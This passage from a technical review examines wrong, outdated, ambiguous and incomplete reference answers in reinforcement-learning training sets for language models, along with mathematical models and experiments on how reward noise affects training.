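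"Verified" therefore means that a person apparently wrote the answer and a model matched it at least once. Ma and colleagues report no human check of the final references and no error rate. Their filter, like others of this kind, removes wrong references that the model never matched but can leave active ones in place. It also discards questions that Gemini always got right. Most of those presumably had correct references, so discarding them raises the share of wrong references among the rest. The published counts do not show which effect is larger.

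A reference can also be just one of several correct short answers. One question in the set asks for the equation of a line in terms of a parameter t, and its reference is x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t. Reversing the sign of every t term gives the same line. A policy that writes the line this way earns the reward only if the checker treats the two forms as equivalent.

Ma and colleagues tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as correct. A rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them, while a small language model trained for the job accepted 78.7%. If Gemini was right, even the better checker rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. The choice of checker had a modest effect on training. After 120 steps, a policy trained with the rule-based checker scored 58.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 60.1% for one trained with the language model as checker.

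Changing a question's format can also make its reference answer incomplete. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the Synthetic-1 dataset, for which a model turned multiple-choice mathematics questions into free-form ones. For example, a question might ask which of 4, 5, 8 and 9 is a prime factor of 30. The answer is 5, but if the conversion drops the options, 2 and 3 are also correct.

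Researchers still train and test models on WebInstruct data. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), which proposes a change to GRPO, reports gains over GRPO of 3.6 points on WebInstruct's own test questions and 1.6 to 2.4 points on three other benchmarks. A larger gain is normal on questions that resemble the training data, but a policy would also score higher if it learned patterns of error that the training and test questions share.

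### What filtering by NaturalReasoning's references achieved

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their references "may contain some noise" but do not estimate how much. Instead they tested whether the references help select good training data. They started with 12,349 science questions and a response to each from Llama 3.3. A model judged whether each response agreed with the reference, and the team kept the 7,646 that did. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the full set and on the filtered set.

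| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.82% | 49.79% |
| All 12,349 responses | 31.82% | 49.92% |
| The 7,646 that agreed with the reference | 32.15% | 50.06% |

Filtering added 0.33 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.14 on the other test, although it removed 38% of the data. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain there is less than one question. Fine-tuning on the full set had also hardly changed the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the filter.

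The result also comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitated Llama 3.3's responses and was never rewarded for matching a reference. It is therefore weak evidence of how NaturalReasoning's wrong references would affect RLVR. The 38% figure is not an estimate of the share of references that are wrong, because Llama 3.3 could have been wrong where the reference was right, and the judge's instructions also covered the quality of the reasoning.

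Fan and colleagues ran a similar test. They had a small model answer each question 16 times, scored the answers against the reference, and dropped questions with a very high or very low average score. Fine-tuning on the selected NaturalReasoning questions gave an average of 57.17% across their benchmarks, slightly below the 57.41% from a random selection of the same size. On another science dataset, whose references came from DeepSeek-R1, the same method beat random selection by 1.4 points. Noisy references could explain why the method did not help on NaturalReasoning, but it is also possible that selecting by difficulty did not suit those questions.

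### Answers that have gone out of date

Jiang and colleagues estimated how many answers had gone out of date in five sets of factual questions. They asked Qwen2.5-14B three times whether each question had a verifiable answer that could change over time, and took the majority answer. On 150 questions that people also labelled, the method found every time-sensitive question but also wrongly flagged a tenth of the 150 as time-sensitive.

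The team then looked up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. Their system searched Wikipedia first. If that was not enough, it split the question into parts and ran up to 15 web searches, stopping once Qwen2.5-14B rated the evidence sufficient. A language model then compared the result with the stored answer. The last column below shows the outdated share of all questions, which is the product of the two shares.

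| Question set | Time-sensitive | Outdated among time-sensitive | Outdated among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% reported, 30–39% implied | 4–5% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% reported, at least 35% implied | at least 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The reported figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions are probably mistakes. Both match, to two decimal places, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the current answer, and both conflict with the paper's other results.

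At least 29.8% and at most 39.3% of BoolQ's stored answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated, based on GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model gave the current answer to 77.8% of these questions. This answer differed from the stored one on 17.1% of the questions and matched it on the other 60.7%, which gives the upper bound. The model matched the stored answer on 73.3% of the questions, including 12.7% where the stored answer was not current. Adding this 12.7% to the 17.1% gives the lower bound. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 35% for Natural Questions. Mistakes by the model that compared the answers could shift these bounds slightly.

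The search for current answers could wrongly flag stored answers as outdated, and it could also miss outdated ones. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, they judged about 90% accurate. A wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the stored answer and make the stored answer look outdated. The prompt for judging the evidence also accepted information that was not the most recent, so an outdated stored answer could match an equally old web page.

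Models often give the outdated answer stored as the reference. The same results imply that the eight models Jiang and colleagues tested did so for 22% to 43% of TriviaQA's outdated questions.

Models are more likely to give outdated answers when they read old documents. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. GPT-4o-mini agreed with current facts 4.4 points more often than with the stored answers when it answered without the passage, but it agreed with the stored answers 14.9 points more often when it had the passage. A search agent, a model trained to look up information before answering, would be influenced in the same way if its documents were as old as its questions.

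### Questions with several valid answers

Many search agents train on question sets such as Natural Questions, which comes from real Google searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. In open-domain question answering, the model gets a question without a passage and must find the answer itself. Several answers may be valid because there is no passage to clarify what the question refers to.

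Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, tried to find every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions, and wrote a more precise question for each answer. They found that over half of the questions were ambiguous. *ASQA* (2022), which reuses these annotations, counts 7,207 questions (51%) as ambiguous, including any that at least one annotator considered ambiguous. Requiring annotators to agree would give a lower figure. The ambiguous questions had between 2 and 46 readings each, and 417 had more than six.

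The reference answer to an ambiguous question is usually valid on one reading, so half of a dataset's questions can be ambiguous without half of its references being wrong. The share of ambiguous questions also doesn't show how often a correct answer goes unrewarded, because that depends on how often the policy chooses a different reading. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "capital of Georgia", which is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. If the reference is Tbilisi, training discourages the answer Atlanta. The policy learns to assume that the question is about the country, but it does not learn a false fact.

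*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. A request for advice on organising a desk is not ambiguous in this sense, because its many good answers are compatible. A single stored answer causes false negatives for both kinds of question. Asking for clarification would help with a question about Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state, but the desk question needs a checker that accepts more than one answer.

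The paper also reports a search of 10.4 million real search queries for ambiguity visible in the wording, such as broken syntax or a reference to something unnamed. Simple rules flagged 124,000 queries, and reviewers confirmed the fault in 1,511 of the 6,336 they examined. If that sample is typical, about 0.3% of all the queries would be both flagged and confirmed. This is far below 51% because the rules detect only visible faults. "Capital of Georgia" is well formed, and recognising that it is ambiguous takes outside knowledge. Filters that check only wording will therefore miss many ambiguous questions.

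### Long references

About half of NaturalReasoning's questions (50.9%) have a reference of ten words or more. Yuan and colleagues describe these references as typically short summaries of the page or "useful clues" to the answer. A clue may not be enough to decide whether a response is correct. One question is how a customer outside the US could sue a Californian company over a faulty app, and what role small claims court, foreign consumer law and Apple's store would play. A summary of one web page is unlikely to cover every valid point, so a checker that follows it closely could reject a sound answer.

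A summary can also make claims that its source does not support, though Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The closest evidence is the 10% of rewritten WebInstruct pairs with new false content, but older models produced those by expanding existing answers, not summarising pages. Forum answers have a different weakness, since readers may vote for an answer because it is clear or came early, as well as because it is correct. MMIQC, an earlier dataset that Yuan and colleagues mention, used the highest-ranked answer to each question on Mathematics Stack Exchange.

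Yuan and colleagues avoided long references in their self-training experiments because exact matching does not work for open-ended questions. Instead, Llama 3.1 8B scored its own responses and trained on the ones it rated higher. The best version averaged 43.7% on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, against 41.1% for fine-tuning on the reference-filtered data. The training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gain shows that NaturalReasoning's questions can be useful even without its references.

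### Small samples and models as judges

The human checks behind these datasets are too small to measure error rates precisely. *Vero*, the recipe for training on questions about images, is unusual in setting an explicit limit. It inspected about 50 examples from each of roughly 100 datasets and kept the 59 datasets that had an annotation error rate below 5% and met its other conditions. With 50 examples, the limit allows at most two errors. A dataset with 10% of its examples wrong would still meet the limit about 11% of the time, and one with 5% wrong would meet it slightly more than half the time.

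Model judges can cover far more data, but they are not independent when the same model builds the dataset. Llama 3.3 rated NaturalReasoning's pages, wrote its questions and references, and scored the questions for quality. It also wrote the responses that the team compared with the references. If the model has learned a false claim, it may approve a page that contains the claim, write it into the reference and repeat it in the response, and the filter would count the two as agreeing.

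Disagreement between a solver and an answer key is also hard to interpret. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports wrong and inconsistent answer keys in its own data, and a solver failed to match about 8% of the keys after repeated attempts. The likely reasons are that some of those keys were wrong and some of the questions were too hard for the solver.

WebInstruct-verified and NaturalReasoning already contain an unknown number of wrong references. If researchers replace 10% of the references in such a dataset with wrong answers, the noise rate will be higher than 10%, and the "clean" version they compare it with will also contain errors.

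## What mathematical models of noisy rewards predict

Nobody has counted the wrong references in most large training sets, but mathematical models give some idea of their effects. The models predict that if a checker makes random errors, training still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. Wrong references break an assumption behind this result and push the policy in the wrong direction on the questions they belong to. Whether the policy recovers depends on what it learns from the other questions.

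### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker has a fixed false positive rate (FPR) and a fixed false negative rate (FNR). Let c be the chance that a rollout is correct. A correct rollout earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR and an incorrect one with probability FPR, so the average reward is:

average reward = c(1 − FNR) + (1 − c)FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)c

The factor in front of c is Youden's index, J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that rewards correct and incorrect answers equally often, and negative for one that rewards incorrect answers more often.

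GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant false positive rate (FPR). Let c be the fraction of rollouts that are correct, and let J be 1 minus the FPR and the false negative rate. On average, a correct rollout scores J(1 − c) above the mean and an incorrect one Jc below it, so the gap between them is J. A checker that flips a quarter of its verdicts at random has a J of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, which halves the gap. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the same scaling for error rates that vary by question and use it to correct the rewards.

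Gupta and Joshi point out that dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect. If the average reward is q, the standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)), and the gap in advantage between correct and incorrect rollouts becomes J ÷ σ. In the earlier example, five of the eight rollouts are correct. If the checker has the right reference, the gap is about 2.1 without noise and about 1.0 when the checker flips a quarter of its verdicts.

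The gap shrinks much more when the policy is nearly always right. At 99% accuracy, a perfect checker produces a gap of about 10, because the few failures stand out among almost uniform rewards. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts makes the rewards vary much more, which reduces the gap to about 1.1.

### Why noise can change the speed but not the destination

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model this signal over a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice among a few ways of solving it, some correct and some incorrect, and calculate how c changes.

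An update can only compare correct and incorrect rollouts if the policy produces both. The average push towards correct answers is therefore proportional to c(1 − c), multiplied by the gap in advantage. This push acts on the policy's internal scores for each answer. Converting the scores into probabilities brings in c(1 − c) a second time, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely move. With J ÷ σ as the gap and η as the learning rate, the simplest version, with one correct and one incorrect solution, is:

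rate of change of c = η × (J ÷ σ) × c²(1 − c)²

J is the only factor on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign determines whether c rises or falls. If J is positive, c rises towards 1, and if J is negative, c falls towards 0. If J is zero, the policy drifts by chance without systematic improvement. Adding more correct and incorrect solutions multiplies the right-hand side by another positive number, which changes the speed but not the direction.

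When J is positive, noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5, but by their own equation this holds only around the middle of the accuracy range. With symmetric flips at this J, noisy training runs at half the speed of clean training when accuracy is 50%, and at about a ninth when accuracy is 99%. A real training run could easily end before it gains the last few points of accuracy.

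The result depends on several assumptions:

- The policy learns each question separately.
- The checker is equally likely to reward any incorrect answer, and equally likely to refuse any correct one.
- Updates are small, and luck in sampling the rollouts averages out.
- The policy already produces a correct answer occasionally. If c starts at exactly zero, it stays there.
- Nothing penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

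The error rates may change during training, in which case the sign of J gives the direction at each moment.

The last assumption matters because GRPO normally includes such a penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a penalty, random noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts, because noise weakens the reward signal and the penalty balances a weak signal sooner than a strong one. The size of the loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. If a policy starts at 20% accuracy and the checker flips a quarter of its verdicts, their formula gives a final accuracy of 41% with a weight of 1, compared with 68% without noise. With a weight of 0.1, both figures exceed 99.9%. Yang and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in their experiments, so this effect is probably small in runs like theirs.

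Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests while Qwen2.5-3B learned to write Python programs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at a J of 0.7, 13.4% at a J of 0 and 0.2% at a J of −0.1. The directions of change match the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would catch up with the clean one.

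The kind of error also mattered. At a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The standard deviation σ can explain this, because at 13% accuracy false negatives make rewards rare and σ small, so the gap J ÷ σ is more than twice as large as with false positives.

### Why a wrong reference reverses the signal

When a question's reference answer is wrong, the incorrect answer that matches it always earns the reward, and the other incorrect answers never do. The following derivation of J for such a question is not from the papers above, but it needs only their definitions.

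Let w be the chance that a rollout gives the wrong answer stored as the reference, and suppose the checker compares answers perfectly. It never rewards a correct answer, so the FNR is 1. Among the incorrect answers, which make up a share 1 − c of all rollouts, it rewards the share w, so the FPR is w ÷ (1 − c). Then:

J = 1 − w ÷ (1 − c) − 1 = −w ÷ (1 − c)

This is never positive. It is zero if the policy never gives the wrong reference answer, which is the inactive case, and −1 if every incorrect rollout gives it. The table applies the definition of J to the eight rollouts. Five end in 12 (the correct answer), two in 15 and one in 9.

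| Source of the reward | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reference, 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right reference, a quarter of verdicts flipped | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wrong reference, 15 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Wrong reference, 9 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Wrong reference that no rollout matches | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An incomplete reference is much less harmful. It causes only false negatives, so J is 1 − FNR, which is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives the stored answer. Training then narrows the policy to one correct answer instead of leading it to a wrong one.

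Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable to wrong keys. If a question has four options and errors are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, a wrong key gives a J of −0.33 regardless of the policy's accuracy. On a free-form problem with hundreds of plausible wrong answers, a wrong key may give a J close to zero.

Rad and colleagues' equation applies to the question with reference 15 if 15 is treated as the correct answer and all other answers as incorrect. This relabelling is needed because the checker treats two wrong answers, 15 and 9, differently. With the new labels, the checker is perfect, so J is 1 and the probability of 15 rises towards 1. Under the same equations, the actual correct answer, 12, loses probability faster than 9 because the policy produces 12 more often and so receives more negative updates for it.

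This reversal does not show up in averages over a dataset. Suppose 20% of the questions have a wrong reference like 15, the rest have right ones, and the policy's answers divide the same way on every question. The average J is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.67), or about +0.67 (the match in size with −0.67 is a coincidence). Pooling the rollouts would give an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 13%, which look like the rates of a fairly good checker. The average J would turn negative only if more than 60% of the references were wrong.

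If the policy learned each question separately, a positive average J would not help on the 20% of questions with wrong references. Accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 80%, with every rollout ending up correct on the questions with right references and incorrect on the rest. Applying "rate, not fate" to the average J would wrongly give a final accuracy of 100%.

### What the policy learns from other questions

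In reality, a model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so an update that improves its algebra on one problem can make the correct answer more likely on another, even if the second problem's reference answer is wrong.

Yang and colleagues give a theorem about this effect. For questions with a wrong reference, it tracks how likely the policy is to give the correct answer relative to the stored wrong one. Questions with right references, which they call clean, push this ratio up by γ(1 − ρ)G_c, and wrong references push it down by ρG_n. Here ρ is the noise rate, while G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean questions and on questions with wrong references. The coupling γ measures how much an update towards the correct answer on a clean question also favours the correct answer on a question with a wrong reference. The two forces balance at the critical noise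 rate:

ρ_c = γG_c ÷ (γG_c + G_n)

If the noise rate is below ρ_c, the correct answer gains on the wrong one early in training, with high probability. Above ρ_c, the wrong answer takes over. If the advantages are equally large on both kinds of question, ρ_c is 50% when γ is 1, 20% when γ is 0.25, and 9% when γ is 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the policy initially favours the correct answer over the wrong reference. This may fail when the wrong reference is an answer the policy is especially likely to give, such as an outdated fact that appears in much of its training text. The theorem also assumes that the coupling is positive on average, that updates are small and that each question gets enough rollouts. It covers only the early phase of training.

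Another weakness is that the theorem assumes the balance of forces. The proof shows that chance variation in the sampled rollouts is unlikely to overturn this balance, but it does not show that the balance holds in real networks. Without a measured value of γ, the formula also cannot predict how much noise a particular run will tolerate.

The critical rate probably also falls during training, although the formula treats G_c and G_n as fixed. Once the policy answers a clean question correctly in nearly every rollout, the advantages on it almost vanish, so training on it does little to improve answers to other questions. In the eight-rollout example, the average size of an advantage is 0.97 with the right reference and 0.87 with 15 as the reference. If γ were 0.5, the critical rate would be 36%. If the policy then reached 99% accuracy on the clean questions, G_c would drop to 0.2 or less and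 the critical rate to about 10%. A noise rate of 20% would be tolerable at first and harmful later. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that, with half the references wrong, accuracy on the affected questions rose at first and later fell behind.

Their version of the theorem that includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model is less convincing. In it, the penalty always lowers the critical rate if the starting model favours the correct answer. But in Rad and colleagues' equations, the penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point from either side, so it would also resist a move towards the wrong answer.

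Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that separates average J from the effect of other questions. It flipped the rewards on a share of the questions, making J −1 on each of them. With 40% of questions flipped, for an average J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though its average J was higher, at 0.4. Weaker coupling between questions or a lower starting accuracy could explain the collapse.

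Training a model on wrong answers may still improve its answers to other questions, and Yang and colleagues' formula leaves out this benefit. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence instead of correctness. The response with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside its training data. It had also gone from wrong to right on both when trained on them directly, so its answers to these two may be unusually easy to change.

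### When wrong references still give right rewards

A wrong reference produces a wrong reward only if the rollout is correct or matches the reference, so the rewards and the references can differ in accuracy. If a share c of the rollouts on a question with a wrong reference are correct and a share w match the reference, then 1 − c − w of the rewards are right. In the eight-rollout example, this is one in eight. If 2% of rollouts were correct and 10% matched the wrong reference, it would be 88%.

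In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a large difference of this kind. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on questions without stored answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the reference. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

Zuo and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems from AIME 2024, using the model's most common answer to each question as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. Most incorrect responses therefore didn't match the incorrect reference and correctly received zero reward, which the paper calls a "Lucky Hit". The figures are consistent with each other if about 13% of the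 responses to questions with wrong references were either correct or matched the reference, since wrong references on 63% of the questions would then cause errors in about 8% of all rewards.

However, 92% is not far above the roughly 87% that a checker would have scored by giving every response a zero, since the model's accuracy on these problems was about 13% before training. Such a checker would have taught the model nothing, because learning depends on which responses earn a reward. Suppose 4 of 32 responses match a wrong reference, 1 is correct and the other 27 are wrong in other ways. The checker grades 27 of the 32 correctly, or 84%, but each of the four matching responses gets an advantage of +2.65, while the correct one gets −0.38. The scatter among wrong answers weakens the reversal but doesn't remove it, since J is −4/31, or about −0.13.

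Training still raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. This gain seems more likely to have come from the 37% of references that were right, together with learning across questions, than from a large number of wrong answers correctly receiving a reward of zero. Test-time reinforcement learning also recomputes its references as the policy changes, so unlike stored references, they can improve along with the policy.

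### When the protection fades

Scattered mistakes limit wrong rewards only when the policy is usually wrong. On an easy question, c is high, and a wrong reference causes a wrong reward for every correct response. The same faulty dataset can therefore produce a larger share of wrong rewards as the policy improves.

When a question has few options, mistakes are also spread over fewer wrong answers. Across six models in Zuo and colleagues' main experiments, training changed scores on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, while scores on the free-form problems of MATH-500 rose by 7 to 40 points. The small number of options may be one reason for the difference, although the models may also have lacked the scientific knowledge that GPQA-Diamond requires.

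*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can concentrate mistakes when the reference answer is chosen by majority vote. If the most common answer is wrong, the reward makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of questions with a wrong majority also rises sharply with difficulty. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1 whether it is right or wrong.

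Their experiments show the result for a whole dataset. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on DAPO-17k, a set of mathematics problems, and at first it did as well as when trained on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the scores on separate tests fell. Even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps. The decline on AIME 2024 was milder, and Zuo and colleagues report that more than 75% of rewards remained correct throughout.

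*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a majority vote that is wrong by chance from a policy whose most common answer is wrong. Sampling more responses makes chance errors less likely, but if the policy's most common answer is wrong, it only confirms that answer. Adding more training samples does not necessarily remove such systematic errors either. The same applies to stored references, since more questions from the same faulty source bring more of the same errors.

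A stored wrong reference can take over in a similar way, but it often starts at a much lower probability than a majority answer, which is by definition the policy's most common one. In Rad and colleagues' two-answer equation, an answer that starts at 1% gains probability about 80 times more slowly than one that starts at 25%. Each match gets a large advantage, but matches are too infrequent to make up for the slower growth. A short training run may therefore be long enough for a common wrong answer to spread but not a rare one.

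## Experiments that put wrong answers into the training data

To measure the effect of wrong rewards, researchers corrupt a known share of them and compare the result with training on clean rewards. Some invert the reward after the checker has compared the model's answer with the reference. Others replace the references with wrong answers. Inverting the reward for a question rewards every incorrect answer to it, while a wrong reference rewards only one.

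### Inverting the reward

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the inverted-reward experiment mentioned above. They trained with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and left the reference answers unchanged. For a random share of the problems, they inverted the reward of all four rollouts, so that correct answers got 0 and incorrect ones got 1.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, peaked at 72.02% when rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Lower noise rates had little effect on peak accuracy or learning speed. At 50%, the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts when J is zero. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40%, though it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% and did worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards. Lv and colleagues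 conclude that only models with strong reasoning ability are robust to noise.

Incorrect responses may still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them could do some good. One experiment tested this idea by giving the policy a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases it used, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer.

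The 40% result looks less impressive beside the result for phrases. Correct rewards took the policy only 5.6 points higher than phrase rewards, which ignored the answer, and inverting the rewards for 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points, about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because it compares the peaks of fluctuating curves, but it measures the damage more fairly than comparing the loss with the policy's full rise from its starting accuracy of 5%.

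The training was also short. Lv and colleagues show 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 questions, a third of the dataset. No question had to be repeated, so an inverted reward was unlikely to entrench a particular wrong answer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the rewards used to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that the model's program passed. The researchers left the tests correct but, with a set probability, flipped every test result for a whole group of rollouts. They redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so a problem with a flipped reward on one pass would usually have the right one on the next.

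At noise rates up to 20%, the average reward on 90 validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The chance that a single program passed all three tests peaked at 75.6% with 40% noise, compared with 81.4% without noise. With 16 attempts per problem, the two policies did equally well. The results for low noise are less precise than they look. Each setting had three to six runs, but at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval still runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

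In a smaller test on graduate-level science questions, a noise rate of 30% did not reduce accuracy. However, clean training had raised accuracy only from 54.0% to 60.0%, so there was little improvement to lose, and each setting was run only once.

Plesner and colleagues give a reason why flipping every reward in a group does limited harm. If each reward r becomes 1 − r, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. With a flip probability of p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, so it points in the right direction as long as p is below 50%. This argument ignores clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how much one update can benefit from changing a token's probability.

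The argument also requires the flips to change from one pass to the next. Errors from a wrong reference persist across passes, and Plesner and colleagues note that their flips do not model persistent errors.

### Flipping whole groups or single rollouts

Lv and colleagues inverted whole questions because they expected flips of individual rollouts to slow learning but hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues instead found that flipping individual rollouts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best validation reward was 86.4% with individual flips and 89.1% with group flips. GLM4 9B, from another model family, showed a similar difference, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

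The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement. If all eight rollouts for a question are correct and the rewards are clean, GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Flipping all eight rewards keeps the advantages at zero because the rewards are still equal. If noise flips only one reward, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Noise in individual rewards can therefore create a strong update where there should be none, and this happens more often as the policy improves.

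Lv and colleagues used PPO, which does not compare rewards within a group, so inverting the rewards of eight correct answers would discourage all eight. Whole-question noise can therefore do harm under PPO in cases where GRPO cancels it.

Random errors can also be harmful in other set-ups. Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipped rewards lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' models by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about six points, so the training set-up probably caused part of the drop.

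### Replacing the reference with an arbitrary answer

The simplest test of a wrong reference uses a single question. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one algebra problem about the wind pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset's reference is 12.8. The team kept the question and replaced the reference with other numbers.

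| Reference | How often the untrained model gave this answer | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (as stored) | 6.3% | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 57.8% | 73.4% |
| 4 | Sometimes | 57.0% |
| 929725 | Practically never | 64.4% |
| None (no reward for answers) | | 65.4% |
| No training | | 36.0% |

These results fit the distinction between active and inactive wrong references. When the reference was 929725, it was inactive: the policy never learned to give that answer, and it scored close to a run in which answers earned no reward. The training objective also encouraged varied output, which helped by itself. The policy did learn to answer 4, making that reference active, and it ended up about eight points below the run without rewards.

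The slightly wrong reference, 12.8, did no visible harm. Reaching it takes almost the same reasoning as reaching 12.7, so training still reinforced a sound derivation. To answer 4, the policy must skip the last step or get it wrong. The harm from a wrong reference may therefore depend as much on how far its derivation departs from the correct one as on whether the policy can produce the answer.

Wang and colleagues also corrupted larger datasets by replacing some of the reference answers with random wrong ones. With 60% of the references wrong, training still worked reasonably well. With 90% wrong, the policy did worse than one trained on a single correct example. The policy rarely produces an answer that matches a random wrong reference, so these references rarely lead to a reward. At 60%, the policy could therefore learn from the remaining 40% of the questions with little interference.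 At 90%, few questions in each batch give a useful reward, whereas every copy does when the batch is filled with one good question.

### Using the model's own wrong answers

A policy is most likely to match a wrong reference that it produced itself. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, answer each DeepScaleR problem 64 times. They used its most common answer as the reference and kept only the problems on which that answer was marked wrong. At the start of training, each wrong reference was therefore the answer the policy gave most often.

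Training on wrong reference answers for 300 steps raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 73.5%, a gain of 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct references. Rewarding any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong, raised accuracy by 13.8 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4 points.

Shao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain from wrong references. Many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so training reinforces reasoning that is largely correct. The policy also has to finish its response and state an answer the checker can read, so training on wrong references still rewards good formatting.

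They also found that almost any reward made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with wrong references or random rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. Simply starting each response with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%.

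However, code cannot fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses that matched the wrong reference and contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was just as large, but gains on harder tests were smaller.

The gains mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with wrong references. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct references had a clear advantage on the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems are newer than the model. Every other reward changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

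### Zhu and Kang's reply

Zhu and Kang reexamined the supposedly wrong references from *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight in a random sample of 20 were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question, and used an algebra program and a second model, GPT-5, to compare these answers with the references. This check, described earlier, removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 questions. A manual review of 100 of GPT-5's decisions found no mistakes.

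The filter did not have to be perfect. If GPT-5 Pro gave a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference, the pipeline discarded the question unnecessarily, which shrank the dataset without making it cleaner.

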